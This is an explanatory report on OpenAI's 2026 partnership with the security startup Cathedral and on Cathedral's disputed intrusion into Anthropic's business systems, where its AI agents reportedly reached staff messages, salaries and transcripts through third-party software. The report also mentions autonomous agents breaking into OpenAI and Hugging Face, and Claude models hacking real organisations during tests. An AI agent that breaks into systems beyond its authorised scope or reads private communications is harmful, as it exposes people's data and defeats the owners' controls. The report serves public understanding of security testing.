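# Reactions to OpenAI's security partnership with Cathedral, a company founded by former DOGE staff

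## What OpenAI announced and who Cathedral is

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that researchers from the cybersecurity startup Cathedral would help test its defences. Cathedral's four founders all used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk in President Trump's second term. A week before the announcement, the Washington Post had reported that Cathedral got into some internal business systems at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Companies often bring in outside security testers with little public notice, but this arrangement made general news because of the founders' DOGE background and the reported access to Anthropic's systems.

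OpenAI and Anthropic both train large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and a coding tool, Codex, while Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Like any big software company, both hold a lot of other people's data. They also hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that US officials worry that Chinese hackers could steal Anthropic's trade secrets and use them to reproduce its models or improve on them.

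DOGE began in January 2025 and no longer exists. Its staff, many of them young engineers, went into federal agencies to cut spending and jobs. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*, writes that DOGE pushed more than 250,000 government workers out of their jobs. TNW's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* reports more carefully that more than 250,000 people left the federal workforce during the campaign, which leaves open how many would have left anyway. Either way, many American readers react to the description "former DOGE staffer" before reading anything else.

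The main events fit into about fifteen weeks of 2026:

- 22 July: Reuters reports that Cathedral has raised $160 million.
- 26 October: the Washington Post reports Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's systems.
- 2 November: OpenAI announces the partnership and, in the same post, bigger rewards for outsiders who report security flaws.
- 3 November: the first news stories on the announcement appear, among them Wright's for the technology site Gizmodo.

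### Paying strangers to break in

The engineers who write a company's software are often badly placed to see its flaws, so companies pay outsiders to look for them. They usually do this through a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people who report security flaws under published rules. A researcher who finds a flaw sends in a report, ideally with a proof of concept, which demonstrates that an attacker could exploit it. The company's engineers reproduce the problem and grade it from low to critical, and the company pays according to the grade. Anyone can take part without an invitation, but researchers are paid only if they find a flaw.

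The reward has to compete with the finder's other options. CyberExperts' *OpenAI's Six-Figure Bug Bounty* lists these as selling the flaw to a broker, posting it publicly, or keeping quiet until someone else finds it. All three are worse for the company than paying the reward, at least if the flaw is serious.

Every bug bounty has a scope, the part of the rules that sets out which systems researchers may test and how. When OpenAI's own programme opened in 2023, for example, it covered security bugs in ChatGPT and in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. It excluded ways of getting a model to misbehave because, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI said such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Researchers had to report those through a separate form.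 OpenAI has since opened a second programme for some of them. It offers rewards of up to $7,500, according to Quinn, who covered the launch for the technology site Digit.

Scope separates authorised security research from illegal intrusion. Companies generally promise not to pursue researchers who stay within it, and breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime in the United States. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, but Anthropic later complained that Cathedral's way in, through third-party software (products bought from other companies), was out of scope.

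A company that wants more than a bug bounty can provide can invite a particular firm to test its security. They agree on targets and dates beforehand, and the testers may work alongside the company's staff, with access the public wouldn't get. OpenAI's partnership with Cathedral looks much more like this than a bug bounty.

### Cathedral

Cathedral has said very little publicly about itself. Wright found that its website showed only the company's name, in white on a black screen, and that its X account had no posts and the description "Securing critical American infrastructure." Most public information about its finances and plans comes from the Reuters story of 22 July, which Dunya News carried as *Ex-DOGE staff launch AI military cyber startup valued at $1.4 billion* (2026).

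Unnamed sources told Reuters that Cathedral raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, two of the largest American venture capital firms, led the round and took board seats. If the valuation includes the new money, as valuations usually do, the investors got about 11% of the company. That is a high price for a stake in a company that had disclosed no revenue or contracts, as TNW noted the next day.

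The same sources, people close to the company, told reporters that Cathedral wanted US government contracts for AI-driven cyber operations, both offensive and defensive, against adversaries including China. They said it was also looking to buy a data centre, or find a partner with one, to have its own computing power. Cathedral has not confirmed the plan, and a spokesperson declined to comment. The line on its X account mentions only defensive operations.

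Offensive and defensive security work both start with finding a way into a system. A defender reports the flaw so that somebody fixes it, while an attacker has a reason to keep it secret and use it. A company that intends to do both for the military is therefore a slightly unusual choice to test a private firm's systems. This doesn't disqualify it, since plenty of good defenders learned their skills doing offensive work, but it makes the terms of the arrangement matter more.

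The four founders, mostly as Wright describes them:

- Gavin Kliger, the chief executive, was a senior software engineer at the data company Databricks and, until April 2026, the Pentagon's chief data officer.
- Luke Farritor interned at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and was on the team that won the $700,000 Vesuvius Challenge by using AI to read a papyrus scroll that a volcanic eruption had charred. He received a Thiel Fellowship in 2024.
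- Marko Elez worked at SpaceX, at X and at Musk's AI company xAI. He resigned from DOGE after the Wall Street Journal linked him to a pseudonymous account with racist posts, and was then reinstated with Vice President JD Vance's support.
- Jack Stein is the least documented of the four. Wright found many LinkedIn profiles under that name and could not tie any of them to Cathedral.

These are strong engineering careers, Farritor's especially, but Wright mentions no jobs at security companies. The biographies are short and may omit relevant work, and Cathedral, with $160 million to spend, presumably employs people besides its founders. Still, the best public evidence that Cathedral is good at breaking into systems is that it broke into Anthropic. A company choosing a tester in late October 2026 had little other public evidence of Cathedral's ability.

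### The post of 2 November

OpenAI announced the partnership in a short blog post, *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*. A security sprint is OpenAI's name for a short, concentrated effort by its staff to find and fix weaknesses. The company said it would bring in "new researchers and security partners" for the next one, to work with its teams, using its models. The news reports on the post name only one partner, Cathedral. OpenAI wrote that Cathedral's researchers "will use OpenAI's models alongside our teams to challenge our defenses".

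That sentence contains most of what is public about the work. Cathedral's people will carry out the attacks, in some form, using OpenAI's models and not only their own tools. They will work alongside OpenAI staff, so OpenAI's engineers should be able to watch at least part of what happens, which was not the case when Cathedral looked for a way into Anthropic.

The post also includes a statement from Kliger, signed as Cathedral's chief executive and co-founder. He praises OpenAI for "setting an important example" by working with outside firms and using its own models to test its defences, and says every company should be considering the same. He adds that the two companies will combine OpenAI's models and security expertise with Cathedral's research to "find weaknesses, test fixes and strengthen this approach to continuous defense". Testing fixes goes further than finding weaknesses, because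 the tester needs to know what the flaw was and how the engineers closed it.

OpenAI's post said that 25% of its product engineers took part in the previous sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Pulling a quarter of them off their normal work takes a lot of staff time, so this is decent evidence that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, though it doesn't show how many flaws they found. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, an account of its automated system for finding and repairing flaws, describes a recent sprint that involved more than 250 people and was run with the urgency of an incident response. This is probably the same sprint, though that is a guess. OpenAI charts the urgent and high-priority findings that staff marked as done in those weeks, but sensibly warns that marking a finding as done doesn't prove that the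 repair works or has been independently verified.

Why do this now? OpenAI's stated reason, in a line that Wright quotes, is that "recent incidents across the industry" show how quickly threats can emerge. The phrase could easily cover the Anthropic intrusion, but there was no shortage of other candidates:

- In late October researchers using an OpenAI model found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language underneath roughly 70% of websites. Governments and other organisations took sites offline while they installed a fix.
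- In September, as Yildirim recounts, an "ethical hack" of OpenAI itself exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts.
- Earlier in the year a group of AI agents, acting autonomously, broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, writes that the agents chained together previously unknown flaws and login credentials that had leaked onto the internet.

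Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, concludes that every company's neglected old software hides significant flaws, which defenders have to find before attackers do. That conclusion is convenient for OpenAI, which sells the models defenders would use, but it also seems right, given that the agents got into OpenAI.

OpenAI had another reason to want to shape news coverage of its security, whether or not it knew a Reuters story was coming. On 3 November, Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the company, that employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. One concern was that staff with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of projects they did not work on. According to EconoTimes' summary, OpenAI responded that it restricts access to sensitive work, that its main code repository does not contain all its code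 or model weights, and that its internal tools are now reviewed regularly. No public evidence connects the Reuters story to the timing of the post.

### What quadrupled

In the same post OpenAI said it was "more than quadrupling our rewards for critical findings" in its bug bounty, without giving the amounts. Those were in a companion post, *Rewarding defenders with bigger bug bounties*. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, sets them out:

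| Kind of finding | Most that OpenAI will pay |
|---|---|
| Critical flaw in a core product (ChatGPT, Codex, the API) | $30,000 before bonuses |
| Exceptional critical finding | $100,000 before bonuses |
| Exceptional critical finding, with bonuses | $172,000 |

*OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) gives the last figure as "nearly $172,000", so the exact maximum is presumably a little lower. The bonuses come from a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty programme. OpenAI will also run short campaigns, with separate bonus pools, for people who test newly launched features.

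It is unclear what increased fourfold. Wright, who had only the first post to work from, suggested it might be the increase from $20,000 to $100,000 that OpenAI announced in March 2025 in *Security on the path to AGI*, and asked the company to clarify. The guess was reasonable but doesn't fit, because that increase was fivefold, was twenty months old, and applied to the top award, which has not changed since. Quinn already gives $100,000 as the maximum, and Pogorelec writes that exceptional findings "remain eligible" for it. Even with every bonus, a researcher can earn at most 1.72 times the old top award, while quadrupling that award would have raised it to $400,000.

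OpenAI pays a range for each grade of severity, and Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. The claim therefore uses the middle of the old ordinary range as its baseline, not the headline maximum. The ranges just before the change are harder to establish. ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards through new bug bounty* gives the programme's original scale, from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones, but not the midpoint for any one grade.

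OpenAI's sentence in the sprint post is about critical findings specifically, and the figure Pogorelec reports doesn't quite establish it because that figure is an average over three grades. If the medium midpoint went up sixfold, the high one fivefold and the critical one only twofold, the average increase would still be more than fourfold. If the critical midpoint itself more than quadrupled, it must have been below $7,500 before, since the new maximum for an ordinary critical flaw is $30,000.

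The increase is still large for someone who reports ordinary flaws, to whom a fourfold rise in typical pay matters far more than a prize hardly anyone wins. OpenAI is also applying the new ranges to reports still waiting for an award, and it will make up the difference on bounties it paid in the 30 days before the announcement. But the money is for anyone who reports a flaw under the programme's rules, and nothing public suggests that Cathedral will be paid this way. OpenAI announced the partnership and the bounty increase in the same blog post, so a reader could easily think the $172,000 has something to do with Cathedral.

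### The missing terms

What Cathedral does get is unknown. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI has given no start date for the sprint, and the early November coverage is silent on most of the other things a customer of OpenAI might want to know:

- whether OpenAI is paying Cathedral, and how much. Cathedral might do the work for access to the models, or for the publicity.
- how long the arrangement lasts, and whether it ends with the sprint.
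- which systems Cathedral's researchers may reach. A test of the ChatGPT website is a very different thing from a test of the servers that hold model weights or customers' conversations.
- how OpenAI vetted the company and the individual researchers.
- what Cathedral may keep afterwards. This covers any data its researchers come across and also what they learn about flaws, including flaws in third-party software that many other organisations run.

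Companies rarely publish these details about their security testers, with good reason in some cases, since a list of the systems under test would help an attacker. The silence is therefore weak evidence of anything improper. An answer on the last item would be the most useful, because Cathedral reportedly wants to do offensive work, and a flaw in a widely used business product is valuable to a military customer until it is fixed. A contract can easily address this, for instance by requiring the tester to report every flaw to the product's maker and delete its own copy of the details. OpenAI's contract with Cathedral may well do so.

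Readers could take Wright's headline about OpenAI hiring the "DOGE alumni" to mean that Kliger and the others now work at OpenAI. OpenAI's word in the announcement was "partnering", which Wright also uses in the body of the story. Kliger speaks in the post as the head of Cathedral, and the researchers are to work "alongside" OpenAI's teams, not in them. "Hire" isn't exactly wrong, since people also talk of hiring a law firm, but that sense implies a fee, and nobody has reported one.

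Unlike OpenAI employees, who answer to OpenAI's managers and would normally have given up their previous jobs, Cathedral's researchers answer to Cathedral. The company has its own investors and its own plans for government work, and it can take on other clients during the sprint. Any control OpenAI has over the researchers comes from the contract and from the access it chooses to give them.

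## Two accounts of how Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems

Cathedral's reputation for breaking into computer systems rests on one piece of work, and nearly everything public about that work goes back to a Washington Post story published on 26 October 2026. Cathedral had drafted a report on how its AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps with little supervision, found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. The Post reviewed the draft, asked an outside expert to read it, and got Anthropic's response.

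Other outlets retold the story within days. Yildirim did so the same morning, and the most detailed retelling is 凤凰网's (Phoenix's) Chinese-language *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The retellings agree on most points, but they all draw on the Post, so they amount to one source. Anthropic's confirmation is much better evidence, because the company had little reason to admit to an intrusion that didn't happen. It acknowledged that Cathedral's researchers got into some of its sales, human resources and IT systems.

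Anthropic has responded publicly to Cathedral through a statement, a spokesperson and an X post by Logan Graham, its cybersecurity lead. Cathedral doesn't seem to have replied. Wright writes that Cathedral "told" the Post how long the work took, but 凤凰网 reports that Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment, so the figure probably comes from the draft. Cathedral's claim that it kept data access to a minimum may come from the draft too. Cathedral could have written it before hearing Anthropic's complaints, although the retellings make it look like a reply to them.

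| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Under 12 hours to find paths to sensitive data | Several days, including failed attempts on Anthropic's own software |
| Way in | Third-party business software | The same |
| What Cathedral reached | Meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, Slack messages | A "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records |
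| What it did not reach | No reported claim to have gone further | Claude conversations, source code, model weights |
| Discovery | Cathedral reported its findings in October | Monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it |
| Rules | Data access kept to the absolute minimum | Out of scope and not fully disclosed |
| Importance | A "wake-up call" for American companies | Cathedral overstated the national security implications |

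### Twelve hours or several days

Cathedral said the hack took 12 hours, while Graham wrote on X that it took "several days". In a fuller explanation to the Post, Anthropic said Cathedral's researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the third-party business tools only when that failed. This mostly explains the discrepancy. Cathedral seems to have counted from the start of the attempt that worked, and Graham from the start of the campaign.

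If so, both numbers can be right. An attacker who began with the business tools could have skipped the failed days, so 12 hours is the better guide to how well those tools protected Anthropic's data. But the 12-hour figure leaves out the failed days, which are some evidence that Anthropic's own software was harder to get into. That evidence is limited because it comes from one new company that gave up after less than a week or so.

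It is also unclear what the agents had done by the end of the 12 hours. According to Yildirim, they needed that long to find paths to the information. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, says they got at the transcripts, salaries and messages "all in less than 12 hours". Finding paths to information takes less time than also going through it, so Tangermann's looser wording makes the agents sound faster than Yildirim's narrower claim does.

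Neither figure means much unless we know how much effort went into it. One agent working for 12 hours is very different from several hundred working in parallel, and the retellings don't give the number of agents, the computing cost or how often a person intervened. The claim that agents found the way in comes from Cathedral, which sells AI cybersecurity tools, but Anthropic hasn't disputed it and it is easy to believe. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during tests.

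### What Cathedral reached

The two lists of data only partly overlap. Cathedral listed meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic named three kinds of system (sales, human resources and IT) and said they held some business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records.

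The companies roughly agree about salaries and job offers, which a human resources system would be expected to hold. In its reported replies, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that Cathedral read Slack messages or meeting transcripts, though "IT systems" could cover both. The mention of contacts and account records comes from Anthropic and is missing from the retellings of Cathedral's draft. These records concern people outside the company, so they are more awkward to admit than an employee's salary, and the admission makes the rest of Anthropic's list a little more believable.

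Anthropic also says that Cathedral did not reach the messages people send to Claude, Claude's replies, source code or model weights. Outsiders can't verify this, since the evidence would be in Anthropic's own logs. But the denial is probably true, because Cathedral had a strong commercial reason to mention model weights if its agents had got near them, and nobody reports that it mentioned them. The scope of the denial about source code is less certain. Yildirim and Chowdhary both write "source code", while 凤凰网 refers to the code of Anthropic's AI systems, which is narrower and would leave out, for example, the code for an internal sales tool.

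Graham wrote that the "most sensitive systems, like model weights and Claude conversations," were not affected. That is the right test for customers, who fared fairly well. It is too lenient for judging what a rival lab or a foreign intelligence service could learn, because staff messages about unreleased models might show what Anthropic is building and which methods work. Neither company has said which messages the agents could open, so it is hard to tell whether those messages revealed any of this, or whether Cathedral overstated the national security implications, as Anthropic says.

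### Who noticed first

"Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," an Anthropic spokesperson told the Post, adding that the company cut off Cathedral's access "the same day". This suggests that the monitoring missed the rest of the activity. "The same day" could also refer to either the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report. If Anthropic cut off access on the day of the alert, its monitoring ended the intrusion. If it did so on the day of the report, Cathedral could have stayed inside for some time after the alert, and the intrusion ended because Cathedral reported it.

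No version of the story gives Cathedral's side of this, which is that it disclosed its findings through Anthropic's testing programme earlier in October, before the Post's story. Chowdhary dates the disclosure to 26 October, but that is when the public found out.

After the report, Anthropic closed the access paths and informed federal officials. It also switched off the affected business software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. The spokesperson said the company had "no evidence" that anyone besides Cathedral had used the flaws. This is only partly reassuring, because an intruder who was careful or left traces only in a supplier's logs might have left no evidence for Anthropic to find.

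Cathedral says that it also notified the suppliers, and that it is withholding their names for security reasons. This is relevant to the worry that Cathedral might keep useful flaws for offensive work, because it reported the flaws that Anthropic knows about to the people who could fix them. The argument over the rules is partly about whether Anthropic knows about all of the flaws.

### Whether the rules allowed it

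Anthropic's Graham called Cathedral's approach "unusual and out of scope" because, in Wright's paraphrase, it relied on multiple flaws in third-party software. Anthropic also told the Post that Cathedral had not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary describes the test as part of an "authorized vulnerability disclosure program", but whether Cathedral's approach was authorized is in dispute.

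Some of this can be checked against the rules Anthropic publishes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for many companies. Anthropic had a disclosure programme there until May 2026. In that programme's policy, Anthropic (2026) excluded any system "owned, operated, or controlled by any third party", even one under an Anthropic web address, and told researchers to follow the owner's disclosure process instead. Graham would be plainly right under that policy.

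But Anthropic closed the programme to new reports on 7 May and sent researchers to its bug bounty. The bounty rules it published that day do not repeat the exclusion. They list findings that earn no reward, including physical break-ins, phishing, attacks that overload a service, and anything that depends on an insider, but they do not list flaws in third-party business software as a category. Researchers may also combine several flaws in one report when this is necessary to show the impact, so using multiple flaws isn't a breach in itself.

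One clause even suggests that Anthropic expected some reports about other companies' software. Under it, Anthropic may choose to pay $100 for flaws that third parties fix with Anthropic coordinating. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the programme excludes third-party flaws entirely, though the payment is obviously not what drew Cathedral in.

Graham may still be right. The published text mentions "in-scope repos" (collections of code) and assets "otherwise defined as core", so the rules depend on a separate list of covered systems. If that list names only Anthropic's own products, a supplier's sales tool is out of scope without any special exclusion. Anthropic also directs researchers to a separate responsible disclosure policy, which may contain the old wording, and it could have revised the bounty rules between May and October. The May text shows only that Graham's reading is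 plausible and that Anthropic had made it harder to see than before.

A more basic difficulty is that a company can permit testing only of systems it controls, not of software that belongs to a supplier and may run on the supplier's computers. Anthropic couldn't change this by rewording its policy. It promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith under the policy, and reserves the right to decide who has done so, but the promise doesn't bind its suppliers. There is no report that Anthropic or any supplier has taken legal action against Cathedral.

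Cathedral's defence concerns a different bounty rule, which limits researchers to what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists. Cathedral says it kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. The bounty's rules are stricter about communications. Researchers must avoid accessing the content of any communications on Anthropic's systems except by accident, must not download or keep any data they collect, and must report any data they come across.

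Slack messages and meeting transcripts are communications. Cathedral wrote that some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, so somebody or something at Cathedral must have read at least a few of them, or at least their titles. This could have been accidental. An agent looking for proof that it has got in may well open whatever it finds, and a few lines would be enough to tell what a conversation was about. But the people who set up the agent knew that it might do this, so "accidental" isn't quite the right word. The rules don't address this point. They mention AI only once, in a provision that allows Anthropic to close false or theoretical AI-written reports without action.

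The complaint about disclosure is harder to assess because nobody has said what Cathedral left out. It may have omitted the days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software. The rules call for detailed, reproducible reports of flaws and an account of any data accessed, but not a list of every unsuccessful attempt, so that omission would be unhelpful but perhaps not a breach. Leaving out systems that its agents had entered or data that they had opened would be a clear and serious breach. A company relies on the testers it invites to report everything they touched, because its engineers have to close every route, not only the one reported. For OpenAI this is the most important of Anthropic's complaints, and Cathedral's own records should be enough to show whether it is fair.

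Two other rules could matter, although Anthropic isn't reported to have invoked them. Under one, researchers must test for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic. 凤凰网 reported, citing people familiar with the work, that Cathedral wanted to highlight the security problems of leading American AI developers. On a strict reading that is a second purpose, but the same reading would rule out any researcher who hopes to give a conference talk about a flaw they found. Motive is a sensitive subject in any case, because Kliger reportedly had a part in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic.

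Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell third parties about a flaw until it gives written permission. It makes an exception for similar flaws in other organisations' services, which would cover Cathedral's warnings to the suppliers. The Post had the draft by late October, and an unnamed Trump administration official told the paper that the report had circulated inside the government. None of the reporters who retold the story explains who passed it on or whether Anthropic had given permission by then.

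### What Alex Stamos made of it

The Post asked Alex Stamos to review Cathedral's report, and he is the only outside reviewer named in the retellings. Stamos is chief information security officer at Cognition, which makes AI coding tools. He previously ran security at Facebook and directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet.

According to 凤凰网, he concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said the risk from third-party applications connected to a company's systems is general and hard to manage. But he also thought the findings exposed lapses in how Anthropic managed its outside suppliers, and that Anthropic could have done better.

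Stamos is unlikely to be biased against Anthropic. In June he organised an open letter from nearly 150 security leaders calling on the Trump administration to reverse its restrictions on access to two of Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Cognition competes with Anthropic in coding tools, which is a small reason to discount his criticism, but on balance it deserves weight.

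Anthropic probably bears some responsibility even if its suppliers' products failed, because it chose which outside tools to connect to its data and how much each could reach. If a flaw in a sales tool exposed Slack messages about unreleased models, Anthropic had probably given some tools too much access. An employee who resigned publicly in September raised a similar concern, criticising the company for, among other things, relying on conventional commercial software.

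Stamos's review doesn't help much with the other disputes. He was working from Cathedral's own report, and nothing suggests that he saw Anthropic's logs or its correspondence with Cathedral. Someone reading the report can judge whether the flaws it describes are real and serious, but can't tell what Cathedral left out, which is what Anthropic complains about. The word "significant" doesn't settle the argument over national security either, because a flaw can expose every salary in a company and still be of little use to a foreign government.

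### How much of "hacked" both sides accept

Headlines about the partnership that say people "hacked into Anthropic" are accurate in the everyday sense. Cathedral's agents got past security controls and reached internal data that Anthropic had not meant outsiders to see, and Anthropic confirms the access. Anthropic doesn't dispute that the agents got in through third-party software, and Cathedral isn't reported to claim that it broke into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic says Cathedral tried to do that and failed. It would be wrong to take "hacked Anthropic" to mean that Cathedral defeated the defences around Claude.

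"Hacked" can also suggest a crime. Anthropic wants the intrusion to look small, but its complaint about scope makes it look less legitimate and so more like an ordinary break-in. Cathedral wants the intrusion to look alarming, but also like responsible research under a programme that invited it. The May rules partly support both companies, since they don't expressly exclude third-party software but do tell researchers to stay out of other people's messages. "Unauthorised" is Anthropic's position, and it can't be confirmed without the list of covered systems and Cathedral's full report to Anthropic.

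## How news outlets reported the partnership

Searches for OpenAI's announcement found eleven articles from 2 to 5 November 2026, all published on the 3rd or 4th. Only Gizmodo's headline is about DOGE or the intrusion. Most of the other headlines are about bug bounties or a partnership with a security firm.

Other outlets certainly covered the partnership too. The Decoder, a news site about AI, for example, ran a story in its German edition, which another German site then summarised. Searches by topic found no stories about the partnership from Bloomberg, Reuters, Axios, the Washington Post, Wired or TechCrunch, but such searches can easily miss a story, so some of these outlets may have covered it.

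The earliest of the eleven is webindia123's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI. It appeared at 9:41 a.m. on 3 November in New Delhi, still the evening of 2 November in California. Three Chinese sites then ran a two-sentence brief. 新浪网's *OpenAI与Cathedral Systems达成网络安全合作* (2026) came from the business news outlet Jiemian, and its headline means "OpenAI and Cathedral Systems reach a cybersecurity partnership". 东方财富网 (2026) and 钛媒体 used the same headline and nearly the same words, so the three are effectively one account.

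Several outlets then covered the bounties. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026), on a German smart-home site, reported that OpenAI was paying security researchers much more. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reported the same news in Italian, and Hale (2026) covered it for TechRadar in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

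In the table, "no" means the subject appears in neither the headline nor the text. The entries for TechRadar and eSecurity Planet cover only the headline and summary line.

| Outlet | Date | What the headline puts first | DOGE | Intrusion | Anthropic's objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| webindia123 (ANI) | 3 Nov | Partnership | No | No | No |
| 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) | 3 Nov | Partnership | No | No | No |
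| 钛媒体 (TMTPost) | 3 Nov | Partnership | No | No | No |
| 新浪网 (Jiemian on Sina) | 3 Nov | Partnership | No | No | No |
| Help Net Security, by Pogorelec | 3 Nov | Bounties | No | No | No |
| SmartHome Kompass, by Schock | 3 Nov | Bounties | No | No | No |
| Punto Informatico | 3 Nov | Bounties | No | No | No |
| TechRadar, by Hale | 3 Nov | A quotation, then bounties | Not in headline | Not in headline | Not in headline |
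| Gizmodo, by Wright | 3 Nov | The founders' past | Headline and text | Headline and text | Text only |
| EconoTimes | 3 Nov | Security sprint and staff warnings | No | No | No |
| eSecurity Planet, by Ticong | 4 Nov | Security testing | Not in headline | Not in headline | Not in headline |

Four headlines lead with the partnership, four with the bounties (counting TechRadar's), two with OpenAI's security work and one with the founders' past. Of the nine articles compared in full, only Wright's mentions DOGE, the intrusion or Anthropic's objections, and it mentions all three. Counting the Chinese briefs as a single article makes that one in seven. Only the three Chinese headlines name Cathedral, and Pogorelec's article doesn't mention the company.

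These counts give a smart-home site the same weight as Gizmodo, which presumably has far more readers. Outlets rarely publish readership figures for single articles, so more people may have seen the DOGE headline than all the others combined.

### Why most stories left DOGE out

A week earlier the founders' background had been hard to miss. Of four October headlines on the intrusion, two mentioned DOGE and one mentioned Musk:

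- Yildirim's in Gizmodo, on 26 October, was "Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic".
- 凤凰网's, in Chinese, said that an AI startup founded by former DOGE members claimed to have breached Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours.
- Tangermann's in Futurism, on 28 October, was "Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours".
- Chowdhary's was "AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours", with no word on who ran the agents.

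"Musk-linked" is the least precise of these descriptions. The reported links are the founders' past jobs at DOGE and, in some cases, at Musk's companies, but a reader could easily think Musk owns or funds Cathedral. The summary line under Tangermann's headline uses the more exact "DOGE-linked" and, unlike any of the four headlines, makes clear that the flaws were in business software that Anthropic used. Chowdhary's headline uses the mildest verb, "reached", but is the only one to present Cathedral's disputed 12-hour figure as fact.

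The drop from three headlines in four to one in eleven probably reflects where the stories came from. The October stories grew out of the Washington Post's reporting on Cathedral, so they began with who Cathedral was. Most of the November stories grew out of OpenAI's posts, which introduced Cathedral by describing what its researchers would do.

The Chinese brief shows how closely some outlets followed the announcement. Its first sentence describes the two companies jointly identifying flaws, verifying fixes and strengthening protection. This closely matches Kliger's promise to "find weaknesses, test fixes and strengthen" OpenAI's approach, but the brief presents it as the content of the agreement and doesn't mention Kliger. The second sentence covers OpenAI's separate commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access to its models for cybersecurity defenders, which ANI also reports near the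 end of its story. Hale's TechRadar headline opens with a quotation that matches an argument ANI attributes to OpenAI, so readers there saw OpenAI's case for its own programme first.

At least two of the writers who left out the DOGE connection probably did not know about it. Schock wrote that the site had found no second, independent source on the new rewards or on Cathedral, although the Post's story was eight days old by then and several outlets had retold it. According to a notice on the page, AI tools research and write the site's news items, which may be why the search missed this coverage.

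ANI's omission is more striking. Wright notes that one post on the account that led to Elez's resignation from DOGE reportedly read "Normalize Indian hate". An Indian news agency would very likely expect its readers to care about this, so somebody probably rewrote OpenAI's post that morning without looking up who had founded Cathedral.

Pogorelec had a better reason for the omission, since the article is about how much OpenAI pays for reported flaws, and Cathedral has no known connection to those payments. EconoTimes had less excuse, because its story appeared more than five hours after Wright's and was about how seriously OpenAI takes security. A dispute over how OpenAI's new tester behaved at a rival company belongs in that story, but EconoTimes described Cathedral only as "outside researchers".

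### Gizmodo's headline word by word

Wright's article had the headline "OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security". The headline as a whole suggests more than the article supports, though nearly every word in it is defensible individually. Editors often write headlines, so Wright may not have chosen the wording.

"Hires" is the least accurate headline verb, because the article itself describes OpenAI as "teaming up with" a startup and "partnering with Cathedral". "Teams up with" would have fitted the headline almost as well.

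The phrase "DOGE alumni" in Gizmodo's headline correctly describes Cathedral's four founders, and it had already appeared in the web address of Reuters' July story about the company. But it makes the partnership sound like an arrangement with four individuals. OpenAI announced a partnership with the company, whose "researchers" will do the work, and hasn't named those researchers. Kliger, the chief executive, may never access OpenAI's systems. The headline also leaves out Cathedral's name.

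Wright writes that Cathedral "reportedly" hacked into Anthropic's systems "as part of the AI lab's bug bounty program". The headline omits both qualifications. Omitting "reportedly" does little harm, because Anthropic had confirmed the access by then. Omitting the bug bounty program matters more, because readers could think the hack was illegal when Anthropic had invited outsiders to look for flaws.

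"As part of the bug bounty program" would also have been contentious in a headline, because three sentences later Wright reports that Anthropic's Graham called the approach out of scope. A short headline has no room for both positions, and "hacked into" is at least neutral on whether the rules allowed it. The "who" is a separate problem, because Cathedral says AI agents found the way in and nobody has reported which people ran them.

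The last three words, "to strengthen security," are ambiguous. They presumably explain why OpenAI wanted these people, but because they come straight after "hacked into Anthropic," they can also be read as the purpose of the hack. That second reading happens to be close to Cathedral's own account.

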